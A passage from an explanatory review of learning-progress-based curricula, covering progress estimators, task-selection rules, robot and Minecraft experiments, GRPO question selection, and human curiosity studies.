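This function maps 0 to 0, 0.1 to 0.5 and 1 to 1, so the first ten percentage points of success take up half the scale. A rise from almost nothing to 5% scores 0.32, while a rise from 95% to almost 100% scores 0.006. The researchers wanted the agent to learn as many tasks as possible, and counted a task as learned at a 5% success rate. The reweighting therefore favors learning new skills over improving existing ones, which the slope alone does not do. A task whose success rate is not changing still scores zero, apart from noise. But when success rates are near zero, the function multiplies differences between them by about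 nine, so a single lucky success on a hard task can look like rapid progress.

### Comparing an agent with an older copy of itself

When progress means better prediction, an agent can avoid comparing one set of attempts with another. It can keep an older copy of its world model, run both versions on the same observation, and reward itself with

(error of the old model) − (error of the new model).

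Some early methods used the model from a fixed number of updates ago, δ. If δ is small, the two models are almost identical and the difference tells the agent little. If δ is large, the agent has to store every version in between. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, found more than three copies impractical. Their alternative, γ-Progress, keeps a single old model whose parameters are a running average of past parameters:

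θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new.

With γ set to 0.9995, the old parameters are on average about 2,000 updates old, and storing them takes as much memory as one extra model.

They tested it with a simulated robot that stood in the middle of a room and could only turn to look at things. Spheres in the four corners stood still, moved back and forth, moved at random, or behaved more like animals or people, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo. The robot had to learn to predict their movements. In the table, a value of 2 means that a robot's final prediction error was half that of a robot that turned at random.

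| Reward | One sphere or pair of each type | Three random movers, one lifelike behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 |
| Old model from one update ago | 2.20 | 2.46 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 |

When the old model was only one update behind the current one, the two were too similar, and the robot usually showed no particular interest in the lifelike spheres. The disagreement reward drew the robot to the random movers because the three models never converged on a common prediction for them. The robots received exact positions instead of images, and Kim and colleagues plotted their learning curves from the best five of ten runs, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Their reward also compares two models on a single observation, a design that Hou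 and colleagues later criticised.

The same comparison would be harder to make for skills. Re-scoring an observation takes only computation, but measuring how well an old policy performs requires running it on the task again. Agents that track success rates therefore mostly rely on records of past attempts.

### Counting decline as well as improvement

Many of these estimators take an absolute value, which gives absolute learning progress, mainly because training a neural network on one task can damage what it learned on others (catastrophic forgetting). If only improvement counts, a skill that is getting worse scores lowest, so the agent neglects it and it gets worse still. With the absolute value, the agent practices a skill that dropped 20 percentage points as much as one that rose 20. Matiisen and colleagues found that using the absolute value improved almost all of their algorithms,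 and the *Minecraft* agent repeatedly forgot and relearned skills when its curriculum counted only gains. Another reason, from Baranes and Oudeyer, is that a robot's body or surroundings can change. If part of the robot breaks, it should return to movements it had mastered and check whether it can still make them.

This works only if the agent attempts the neglected task, because it can't otherwise detect the decline. Some methods retest every task at each round, which Pappalardo and colleagues note requires additional evaluation.

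The absolute value also turns random variation into apparent progress. With 20 attempts in each window, the measured change for a fair coin averages zero because lucky and unlucky differences cancel, but its absolute value averages about 0.13. The average is about the same for a task on which the agent has improved from 50% to 55%. An agent that uses short windows can therefore end up tossing the coin, which learning progress was supposed to prevent. Using windows four times as long halves the coin's average absolute change.

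### Tasks that vary continuously

So far, each task has had its own record of attempts. But a robot that can reach for any point on a table has infinitely many goals and will almost never try the same one twice. To measure its progress, it has to combine attempts at similar goals, which requires deciding which goals are similar.

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), the mechanism behind the AIBO experiment, measured the fall in prediction error separately in different regions of the robot's experience. Its successor, Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (R-IAC), did the same with a refined procedure. Both explored the space of motor commands, and Baranes and Oudeyer argue that this becomes inefficient beyond about ten dimensions. It can also lead a robot to learn ten ways to push a ball forward instead of how to push it in ten directions. Their system, SAGG-RIAC, divides up the space of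 goals instead. One of their robots, a quadruped, had 24 motor parameters, but its goals specified only its final position and orientation.

The system begins with a single region covering all goals. Once the robot has attempted a set number of goals in a region, the system generates random ways to cut it in two and keeps the one with the highest value of

(attempts on one side) × (attempts on the other) × (difference in interest between the sides).

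Suppose a region contains 40 attempts. A cut into two groups of 20, with interest of 0.3 and 0.1, scores 20 × 20 × 0.2 = 80. A cut that separates five attempts with interest of 0.5 from 35 with interest of 0.1 scores 5 × 35 × 0.4 = 70. The rule favours regions that differ in progress but discourages very small ones, whose interest estimates would be mostly noise. As the robot learns, the boundaries increasingly separate goals it is getting better at from those it has mastered or cannot reach.

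Splitting has its own problems. Every cut leaves fewer attempts in each region, and R-IAC tends to split too much. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, limited this by requiring at least 20 attempts on each side of a cut and setting a minimum width for regions. They also proposed an alternative without fixed boundaries, called ALP-GMM, for absolute learning progress with a Gaussian mixture model. After each attempt, it does the following:

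1. It finds the most similar task in the agent's entire history and computes ALP = |*r*_new − *r*_old|, the absolute difference between the two rewards.
2. It periodically takes the last 250 tasks with their ALP values and fits between two and ten Gaussians to them. Each Gaussian is a soft-edged cluster of tasks with similar progress.
3. It picks a cluster with probability proportional to its average ALP, and draws a new task from it. It draws a fifth of its tasks at random from the whole space, so that it can notice progress elsewhere.

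Portelas and colleagues compared ALP-GMM with R-IAC and with Covar-GMM, an older method that fits Gaussians to tasks, rewards and times together, and looks for clusters in which reward rises with time. Covar-GMM ignores falling reward and uses only recent attempts. The learner was a simulated two-legged walker on tracks with stumps of varying height and spacing. After 20 million steps, it had mastered 39.6% of the test tracks with ALP-GMM, 33.3% with Covar-GMM, 32.1% with R-IAC and 18.2% with random tracks. When many stumps too high to cross were added, the share mastered fell to 20.5% with R-IAC but only to 34.3% with ALP-GMM. A larger four-legged walker could learn almost any track, and for it random choice did about as well as ALP-GMM.

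The methods ranked differently on an artificial problem with no neural network, in which practising one cell of a grid raised its reward and eventually unlocked its neighbours. Covar-GMM usually did best, perhaps because it ignores declines in reward, which never happened in this problem. In some versions with three or four dimensions, R-IAC did worse than random choice.

ALP-GMM measures progress from single pairs of attempts, so it relies on averaging within clusters to remove noise. For pass-or-fail tasks, averaging would not be enough. If a task has a constant success rate *p*, two attempts at it have different outcomes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so its average ALP stays at that value even though the agent is making no progress. For a coin toss, the average would be 0.5 however many tosses were included. The problem is less severe for the walker because its rewards were graded, although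 they also varied by chance from track to track.

### Using the success rate as a shortcut

*p*(1 − *p*) is also a popular criterion on its own. It is 0 for tasks the agent always passes or always fails and peaks at 0.25 when the success rate *p* is one half, so it formalizes the rule of intermediate difficulty. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) call it learnability in *No Regrets*. They reason that *p* is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − *p* is the room left for improvement, so the product is the expected improvement. They also cite a proof that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the task with the highest *p*(1 − *p*) gives the largest expected improvement at each step. *LearnAlign* (2025) argues that this is the only smooth, symmetric, single-peaked function with the right properties, but the argument is weak, since the square of *p*(1 − *p*) peaks at the same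 success rate and has the same zeros.

The shortcut is much easier to estimate than a slope. It needs no history, and errors in *p* barely change the score near its peak. With 20 attempts at a true rate of 0.5, the estimated rate is typically off by 0.11, but that lowers the score only from 0.25 to about 0.24. Rutherford and colleagues ran their agent on thousands of random mazes and similar levels, kept those with the highest scores, and drew half of its training levels from them. This beat several established curriculum methods, which spent much of their time on levels the agent could already solve. None of those methods selected levels by learning progress, so the comparison doesn't show which criterion is better. The measure has since become common, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses it to track how close an agent's training levels are to the edge of its abilities.

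Language-model training provides a further reason for it. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all *G* attempts pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from the question. This happens with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the model's success rate on the question. With eight attempts, the probability is less than 1% at a success rate of one half and 43% at one tenth. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) found that about half of the groups in mathematics and two thirds in programming were uninformative when questions were chosen at random, and that favouring questions with varied rewards raised accuracy on both. On a research task with partial credit, only 1% of groups were uninformative. Rewards varied by similar amounts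 on every question, so the criterion barely distinguished between questions, and the final score did not improve.

Varied outcomes give the learner a signal, but they do not guarantee that it can improve. The shortcut, *p*(1 − *p*), matches true progress when the success rate *p* follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, whose slope is *kp*(1 − *p*), and the rate *k* is the same for every task. For guessing coin flips, *k* is zero because practice does not help. In the *Minecraft* study, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, its success rate can never exceed 20%, so the task still scores 0.16, nearly two thirds of the maximum of 0.25, after the agent has learned it perfectly.

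The table compares the criteria on invented cases. The third column gives the average result for an agent with 20 attempts in each window, and the fourth uses the current success rate.

| Task | True change in success rate | Measured absolute change | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered or impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improving quickly, 30% to 50% | +0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Improving slowly, 50% to 55% | +0.05 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
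| Being forgotten, 90% to 70% | −0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Learned, but capped at 20% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The measured change at least separates the quick learner and the forgotten skill from the rest. The shortcut ranks the coin as high as the quick learner, so it is safest where few tasks depend heavily on luck and most half-solved tasks can be learned, as with mazes or mathematics problems.

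Predicting the success rate instead of measuring it introduces another error. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predictor may give a question a 50% chance of success because it cannot distinguish whether the question is very easy or very hard, and in either case the true value of *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero. The paper therefore trains the predictor on how much rewards actually varied. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that *p*(1 − *p*) also does not measure novelty or diversity, so a hundred near-copies of one problem that the agent solves half the time would all score highly.

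### Progress after adapting to a task

All of these measures record how well an agent does on its first attempt at a task, but some agents are meant to learn an unfamiliar task over several attempts. Suppose an agent used to be lost in a new maze even after 20 attempts, and now finds the exit by the tenth. It still fails every first attempt, so its ordinary learning progress is zero, although it has become much better at learning mazes. Research on people has a related idea, latent learning progress, for improvement that does not yet show in performance.

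In January 2026, *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* proposed measuring progress after the agent has adapted. The agent makes a series of attempts at a goal *g* in an environment *M*, remembering what happened in earlier ones. The early attempts don't count, and the difficulty *d* is one minus the success rate over the last few. Post-adaptation learning progress is the change in this difficulty over a period of training Δτ:

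LP_post = | *d*(*g*; agent now, *M*) − *d*(*g*; agent Δτ earlier, *M*) |.

The paper proposes the formula but leaves testing it to future work. In its experiments, goals were instead sampled evenly from those with a predicted post-adaptation difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9.

Noise would be a serious obstacle because the experiments scored only the last five attempts in each series. If these attempts were independent and the success rate was near one half, the standard error of LP_post from two such series would be about 0.32, twice that of the 20-attempt windows. Each series would also include many unscored attempts. An agent could reduce the noise by pooling evidence from similar goals. The paper already trains a network to predict the difficulty of untried goals, and *MAGELLAN* similarly trains language-model agents to predict their own competence and learning progress.

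## From progress estimates to a choice of task

An agent with a progress estimate for each task still has to choose a task. Most systems choose partly at random instead of always taking the task with the highest estimate, because the estimates are noisy and a task the agent stops trying keeps its old estimate.

### The selection loop

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, describe a typical loop. For an agent with *N* tasks, it runs as follows:

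1. Estimate the absolute learning progress |LPᵢ| of each task *i* from its recent results. At the start there are no results, so every task is equally likely.
2. Turn the estimates into probabilities: *p*ᵢ = ε/*N* + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / Σ|LPⱼ|.
3. Draw a task. If the task covers many goals, such as pushing a cube to any point on a table, draw one of those goals at random.
4. Attempt the goal and adjust the policy.
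5. Add the outcome to the task's record and return to step 1.

The number ε is the share of choices that ignore progress, and Colas and colleagues set it at 0.4. Their agent also uses one episode in ten as a test, in which it attempts a randomly chosen task without the random variation it normally adds to its actions. Only these tests count towards the progress estimates.

Systems differ mostly in step 2. Suppose the robot arm from the opening example has measured an absolute change of 0.20 for grasping, 0.05 for the coin (by chance), and zero for the button, the iron weight and stacking. The table shows how often the arm would choose each task. The last column shows how often it would choose the coin later, when grasping has levelled off and the coin's 0.05 is the only score above zero.

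| Rule | Grasping | Coin | Each other task | Coin, after grasping levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (always the highest score) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Greedy, with 20% random choices | 84% | 4% | 4% | 84% |
| Proportional to progress | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Proportional, with 40% random choices | 56% | 20% | 8% | 68% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.05 | 91% | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.2 | 39% | 18% | 14% | 24% |

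The greedy rule makes full use of a good estimate, but if one task scores 0.20 and another 0.19, the second gets no practice, just as if it had scored zero. Proportional choice divides practice more evenly. However, it depends only on the ratios between scores, so when real progress runs out, the remaining noise in the scores determines the choice.

Softmax gives each task a probability proportional to exp(|LPᵢ|/τ), where τ is the temperature. The probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so they become nearly equal when all the scores are small. But someone has to match the temperature to the typical size of the scores. Matiisen and colleagues used 0.0004 in their addition experiments, where a temperature of 0.2 would have made their choices almost uniform. They also compared softmax with a greedy rule that included some random choices, and which rule did better depended on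 how they estimated progress.

They also tried a method with no temperature. It keeps the last few changes in score for each task, draws one change at random from each list, and picks the task whose draw is largest in absolute value. A task with consistently large changes is picked most of the time, and a task whose changes are only sometimes large is picked some of the time.

OpenAI's *Minecraft* agent had over a hundred tasks, and its designers worried that it would spend all its practice on one or two and forget the rest. To prevent this, in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, they expressed each task's score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average. They then passed it through an S-shaped function that flattens at the top, so that a task with an exceptionally high score got little more practice than one with a high score.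 Roughly the top fifth of tasks received about 90% of the practice.

An agent using the greedy or proportional rule would never return to stacking while another task had a score above zero, unless it sometimes chose tasks at random. But random choices waste some attempts on the button and the weight.

### A bandit whose payoffs shift

In this loop, choosing a task is a bandit problem with learning progress as the reward. The rewards change as the agent practises, so it cannot settle on one task and has to keep checking the others. For example, practising grasping leaves less progress to be made at grasping. It can also increase the progress available in stacking, which the agent has not been practising, and it may damage other skills stored in the same neural network.

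Some bandit algorithms have guarantees that hold even if an adversary sets the payoffs. Matiisen and colleagues found that these performed poorly as teachers. They argue that such algorithms assume nothing about how payoffs change, whereas learning curves usually change smoothly, and a simpler method can take advantage of that.

A bandit rule also doesn't account for how the current choice of task affects later rewards. Matiisen and colleagues first state the full problem, in which a teacher program chooses tasks for a learner. The state is the learner's complete state, including its network parameters, which the teacher can't observe. The teacher observes only the score on the task it has just set, and its reward is the change in that score since the learner last practised the task. Over a whole training run, the intermediate scores cancel, as the errors did for the lamp, so if every score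 starts at zero, the total reward is the sum of the learner's final scores on all tasks.

A teacher that maximised this total would thus aim for broad competence. It might spend 200 attempts on a task with no visible progress because mastering that task would make five others learnable. But finding such a plan by reinforcement learning would require many complete training runs, and the teacher is meant to train the learner only once. Matiisen and colleagues therefore use bandit rules instead, which follow the progress visible now. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner made a similar simplification for their robots, which maximised only the progress expected from the next action.

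The cancellation also fails for absolute progress. If a skill rises from 0% to 80%, falls to 30% and recovers to 80%, its changes add up to 0.8, which is what the agent has learned, but their absolute values add up to 1.8.

### Taking up tasks and dropping them

Matiisen and colleagues describe how the loop should ideally behave. The robot arm would spread its attempts evenly across tasks at first, then shift them to grasping, and then to stacking once a few stacking attempts had succeeded. When it stopped improving at any task, it would spread its attempts roughly evenly again.

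If an agent learns easy skills before hard ones, that is weak evidence that the rule is working. Colas and colleagues point out that an agent choosing tasks at random may also learn the simple skills first, because they are simple. Better evidence would be that the agent moved its practice from one task to the next and ended up with more skills than it would have under another rule.

### The robot on the play mat

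The AIBO robot that Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner placed on a baby's play mat typically chose 35% of its actions at random and used the greedy rule for the rest. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite, but it could not walk. Five numbers set the details, such as the angle of the bash and the depth of the crouch. When it wasn't acting at random, the robot generated a sample of possible actions, looked up how much its predictions had recently improved for each kind of action, and took the action whose kind had improved most.

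At first, the robot's movements had little to do with the toys. Later it aimed them at the toys, often with the wrong action, and eventually it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite and bashing the one it could bash. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues emphasise in *The Playground Experiment*, an earlier account of the robot, that nobody had constructed this sequence by hand. The runs shared a general direction, but the order of particular activities varied, and some runs skipped a stage.

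Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner argued that scores on predefined tasks are a poor way to judge a robot that develops without a task. They instead described the stages of its behaviour, as a psychologist describes a child's. The play-mat runs therefore show that progress-seeking can produce an ordered sequence of stages on a real robot, but they do not include a count of its skills or a comparison with a robot that chose its actions differently.

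### Replacing a hand-made curriculum

Matiisen and colleagues tested whether a progress-based teacher could match a curriculum designed by a person. They used addition and maze tasks.

The addition experiment used numbers of up to nine digits and measured how much training the network needed to reach 99% accuracy. When one setting limited the length of both numbers, teachers that used absolute progress beat both an even mix of lengths and the best hand-made curriculum. These teachers started with short numbers, moved on to longer ones, and kept returning to short ones to prevent forgetting. When the two lengths varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and the even mix was competitive.

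The mazes formed a five-stage course in *Minecraft*. The first was a single room with a target. The next two each had a second room, one behind lava and the other behind a wall, and the last two had three and four rooms. An agent that trained only on the four-room maze made no progress, and one that trained on an even mix of all five learned slowly. With the progress-based teacher, an agent reached about the same level as with a hand-made schedule that switched mazes after fixed numbers of steps.

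The maze result comes from three runs per method and excludes some failed runs. Agents in the first room could score almost as well by driving backwards in circles as by looking for the target. The researchers added a penalty for moving backwards, but they still had to discard some runs.

Both experiments aimed to reach a final task quickly and used the other tasks as preparation, so they provide little evidence about breadth. The progress-based teachers were also soon surpassed. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) presents a method that considers how far the learner has mastered each task. With this method, the learner needed significantly less training on the addition problem than with two of the best teachers from the earlier study.

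### Learning to use tools

Breadth was the main measure in a series of experiments on goal exploration processes. In these methods, an agent sets its own goals and uses the result of each attempt to improve at other goals too. If it tries to push a ball to the right and the ball goes left, it has learned something about pushing the ball left.

*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in three environments where some objects could serve as tools for moving others. In the first, a simulated arm could pick up a stick with a magnet on its end and use it to move a toy. In the second, a *Minecraft* character could use a pickaxe to break through blocks and reach a cart. In the third, a real humanoid robot could work a joystick that controlled a second robot, which could push a ball. Each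 environment also contained objects that the agent could not influence, such as a cat and a dog that moved at random in the simulated arm's environment.

The agent first chose an object, at random one time in five and otherwise favouring objects it was getting better at controlling. It then picked a random goal for that object, recalled the past movement that had come closest to the goal, and tried a variation of that movement. To measure breadth, the researchers divided each object's possible positions into cells and calculated the share of cells the object had reached. The table gives the median percentage for some of the objects.

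| Object | Random actions | One hard object only | Random object | Object with most progress | Hand-made sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stick (simulated arm) | 0 | 0 | 36 | 61 | 67 |
| Toy moved with the stick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pickaxe (*Minecraft*) | 6 | 7 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| Joystick that controls the second robot | 0.9 | 0.4 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Ball pushed by the second robot | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

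Agents that practised only with the hardest object did no better than agents that moved at random, because practising with each tool helped the agent discover how to move the next object. When the simulated arm pursued goals for its hand, it accidentally moved the stick in about 1.5% of attempts and almost never moved the toy. When it pursued goals for the stick, it moved the toy in about 0.1% of attempts, and it could learn from those rare accidents. The agents' own progress scores rose first for the hand, then for a stick and then for a toy. They stayed at zero for the fixed objects and very low for the cat and the dog.

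The choice of object mattered less than these numbers suggest. When Forestier and colleagues removed the uncontrollable objects from the simulated arm's world, random choice did about as well as choice by progress. How the agent varied its movements had a larger effect. Normally it varied a movement only from the moment the object began to move, so an arm that had grasped the stick would grasp it again. When it varied the whole movement instead, median coverage for the stick fell from 62% to 13%.

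Reaching a cell once is also easier than reaching it on demand. In a later test in *Minecraft*, agents that had chosen objects by learning progress moved the pickaxe close enough to the requested place for 45% of goals, compared with 40% for agents that had chosen at random. For the cart, the figures were 11% and 9%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

An earlier version of the work, by Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), found similar results for choice by progress and random choice on the humanoid robot, but it had only three runs per method and 5,000 attempts per run. The advantage of choosing by progress appeared in the later version, with more runs and about four times as many attempts. Even then, the robot remained interested in its own hand long after it had discovered the joysticks, because it could still learn so many hand movements.

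### Distractions, forgetting and a faulty sensor

The tool-using agents stored every movement they tried. Colas and colleagues instead wanted a single neural network to learn all the skills, which makes forgetting more likely. Their agent, CURIOUS, controlled a simulated robot arm in front of two cubes. It could practise four kinds of task: reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. They compared it with an agent that had the same network but chose among the kinds of task at random. They measured breadth as the average success rate on goals the arm could achieve.

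The first comparison included up to seven impossible tasks, such as pushing cubes that moved at random out of the arm's reach. The advantage of CURIOUS grew with the number of impossible tasks, mostly because random choice makes more of its attempts on them. With four possible tasks and seven impossible ones, random choice makes only 4/11 of its attempts, or 36%, on tasks the arm can learn. If the impossible tasks show no progress, the selection rule with ε = 0.4 makes about 75% of its attempts on learnable tasks.

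The evidence on forgetting comes from a single run. After about 80,000 episodes, the agent began to fail more often at placing a cube, for no obvious reason. This raised the absolute progress score for that task, and the agent practised it more.

Because the researchers could not cause forgetting on demand, they simulated a fault. Partway through training, they shifted the perceived position of one cube by 0.05 units, the largest error allowed in a successful push. The fault affected one of four kinds of task, so average success fell by about a quarter. CURIOUS took 43,000 episodes to regain 95% of its earlier performance, and the random agent took 78,000. Each figure is based on ten runs. CURIOUS used progress to choose both what to practise and which stored experiences to train on, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

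As on the play mat, the order of learning was only partly fixed. In five runs that Colas and colleagues examined, the arm always learned to reach first and push second. In some runs it then learned to place a cube before it learned to stack, in others it did the reverse, and in others it learned both together. The order of these later skills could depend on luck, because a few early successes at one task raised its progress score, which led to more practice and more successes.

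### Collecting items in *Minecraft*

OpenAI's study had far more tasks and the most direct measure of breadth. The agent received the name of one of 107 items, from dirt to diamond tools, and had five minutes to obtain it. Many items depend on others, since a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone and a stone pickaxe to mine iron. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* explains why choosing tasks at random should work badly here. If *N* tasks form a chain and the agent can learn only the next one, uniform random choice gives that task only 1/*N* of the attempts.

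The researchers counted the items that the agent could obtain on request more than 5% of the time.

| Choice of item | Bonus for collecting other items | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| Even | None | 17 |
| Even | For every item | 43 |
| Even | Only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
| By improvement only | Only for items not yet learned | 79, with repeated collapses |
| By absolute progress | Only for items not yet learned | 82 |

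Even when tasks are chosen well, an agent given an unfamiliar request cannot know which of its existing skills would help, and it may behave almost at random. The bonus, a small reward for picking up any item regardless of the request, keeps it doing useful things. But the agent may spend its five minutes collecting items it can already get if the bonus covers them too. The researchers therefore removed an item from the bonus once the agent succeeded at it more than 10% of the time, and restored it if the success rate dropped again.

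Most of the gain came from the bonus, which took the agent from 17 items to about 70 while items were still chosen evenly. Choosing by absolute progress added about 12 more. The researchers did not test choosing by progress without the bonus, so the study does not show what the selection rule would achieve alone. Each row reports a single run, because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but the researchers report that runs varied little.

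The agent changed which items it practised as it learned. It first learned to obtain items from the surface, then stone tools, then most of the iron items and those made with redstone, a mineral found deeper underground. By the end, it could obtain half of the gold items and a few of the diamond ones. It also learned every item that the agents in the other runs had learned. However, the 5% threshold is low, and an agent can pass it by succeeding only slightly more than once in 20 attempts.

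When the curriculum counted only improvement, the agent sometimes lost many of its skills at once. If it got slightly better at collecting saplings, for example, the curriculum requested them more often, so the agent spent more time on the surface and improved at collecting other items there. The curriculum then requested surface items even more often, and the agent's underground skills faded. Only 24 of the 107 items were on the surface, so the number of items it could obtain fell sharply. After 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the curriculum detected some improvement underground and the agent quickly recovered its skills, until the cycle began again. Choosing tasks by absolute progress prevented these collapses, and returning to old items occasionally was enough to preserve the skills.

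## Evidence that people follow learning progress

The *Minecraft* agent chose tasks by progress because its designers programmed it to. Psychologists have to infer the rule a person uses, so they let people choose freely among several activities, track each person's success and progress on each one, and test which better predicts the next choice.

An early experiment, by Adrien Baranes, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Jacqueline Gottlieb in 2014, found no sign that people seek learning progress. Adults chose among 64 games and reported how much they thought they had improved. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) write in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that these reports did not predict people's next choices. People tended to move from easier games to harder ones and to prefer games they had not played. But people may be poor judges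 of their own improvement, so later studies calculated it from their behavior.

### Four families of monsters

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 adults online a choice of tasks much like the robot arm's. On each trial, a person picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, guessed which of two foods a member of that family liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on both features together. In the fourth, the computer picked the food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory guesses per family, everyone had 250 free choices. Each person received one dollar regardless of performance.

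The researchers told 196 of these people to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 only to play as they liked. People who expected a test chose the random family 37% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split. People without a learning goal favoured the easiest family, choosing it 33% of the time.

To find the rule behind the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a value for each person:

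value = *w*₁ × (success rate) + *w*₂ × (absolute learning progress).

A softmax turned the values into probabilities. The success rate covered the last 15 guesses at that family, and progress was the absolute difference between the average success over the first ten and the last nine of those guesses. The researchers fitted the two weights separately for each person, leaving out 17 people who had not mastered any family. They compared this model with models that used only success, only progress, or neither, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC penalises poor predictions and each extra parameter, so lower is better. Random choice has an AIC of 693. The combined model averaged 492 and was the best for 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of the others.

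The combined model beat each person's next-best model by about 22 points on average. Over 250 choices, this is a small gain, raising the probability the model gives to a typical choice from roughly 36% to 38%. The average weight on progress was also close to zero, at 0.06 for people who expected a test and 0.08 for the rest, on a scale from −1 to 1. Individual weights varied widely around these averages, so although progress helps to predict what people choose, many people must have avoided activities where their results were changing.

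As with the coin, changes due to luck also count as absolute progress. Someone guessing at the random family would show about 14 percentage points of it on average. Part of people's apparent preference for progress could therefore be a preference for activities with mixed results.

### When to leave and where to go next

Choosing an activity involves two decisions: whether to stop the current one and what to do instead. Poli and colleagues separated these decisions in a 2022 experiment with 55 students. Students chose one of three cartoon characters that hid behind a hedge, then clicked where they expected it to reappear. Each character reappeared around one spot, with some random scatter, and occasionally moved to a new spot. One scattered widely but rarely moved, one scattered little but moved often, and one was in between. Students could switch characters whenever they liked and were not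 rewarded for good guesses.

Here progress meant the fall in prediction error from one round to the next. When progress was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a student would switch characters were about 12% lower. Novelty had no clear effect on whether students switched, but it influenced which character they chose next more than expected progress did. An advantage of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of picking a character by 2.4, and the same advantage in expected progress multiplied them by 1.3. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

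This study defined expected progress as the student's latest error minus the error they could expect next time. Expected progress is therefore high whenever the last guess was unusually bad, which can happen by chance. A student who returns to a character that has just surprised them will seem to be choosing it because they expect to learn.

In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave a touchscreen version of the task to four-year-olds and analysed the choices of 87 of them. The children played for about four minutes on average. Like the adults, they preferred characters that were newer to them and characters that offered more expected progress. The size of the expected error made no clear difference to their choices.

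Children whose guesses improved over time were less likely to leave a character while they were making progress, whereas children whose guesses did not improve were more likely to leave when progress was high and tended to stay with familiar characters. The group as a whole did not get measurably better at the game, so this is weak evidence that following progress helps young children learn. The results do not show whether staying with familiar characters made some children perform worse or whether children who found the game hard stayed with what they knew.

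### Success, novelty and mixtures

A simpler explanation is that people respond to how well they are doing now, or to novelty, and that progress only appears to matter because it goes along with these. Novelty is a serious alternative explanation for young children in particular. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* reports an experiment that separated how new something looked from how much a child had left to learn about it. Novel appearance alone made young children explore more, presumably because it captured their attention. A child who tries the new character may therefore not be seeking information.

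Current success strongly influences what adults choose to explore. In the monster experiment, people who expected a test tended to favour families with low success rates, and people without a learning goal favoured families with high ones. The weight on progress hardly differed between the two groups. Ten and colleagues also found that both success and progress remained important when they added familiarity to the model.

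Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021) compared more of these accounts in *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, using the choices of 159 people who had no learning goal. They built 16 models from four quantities: the success rate, the variance of the outcomes, and the recent change in each. For right-or-wrong guesses with success rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the comparison included the rule of intermediate difficulty.

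The model that most often performed best combined the success rate with both kinds of change. In general, models with three or four ingredients predicted choices better than simpler ones, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. Models with a single ingredient could reproduce the behaviour of people who mostly chose the easiest family, but not that of the 30 best learners, who spent more time on harder families. People differed most in how they weighed the variance and its change.

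The same analysis casts some doubt on the earlier way of measuring progress. For 92% of people, at least one of the new models outperformed the earlier model, which combined success and progress over a fixed window of 15 guesses. Most people's choices fitted a measure of progress that compared current performance, estimated over about the last ten guesses or fewer, with an older estimate that often reached back much further. These results support the idea that some form of progress is one of several influences on people's choices, but they do not settle which form people use.

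### Progress that scores do not show

These measures are all zero for someone who keeps failing. Yet a person trying to open a combination lock gets closer with each wrong combination they rule out. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people track this hidden improvement, which it calls latent learning progress.

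They tested the idea with 175 undergraduates who played alchemists. In each of 144 rounds, a student chose one of six potions, picked ingredients in order, and saw whether the flask filled. Two-ingredient potions had 12 possible recipes and four-ingredient potions had 24. Some potions shared parts of their recipes, so solving one could help with another. For a potion the student had not yet solved, the researchers calculated

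distance left = 1 − (different recipes tried) / (possible recipes),

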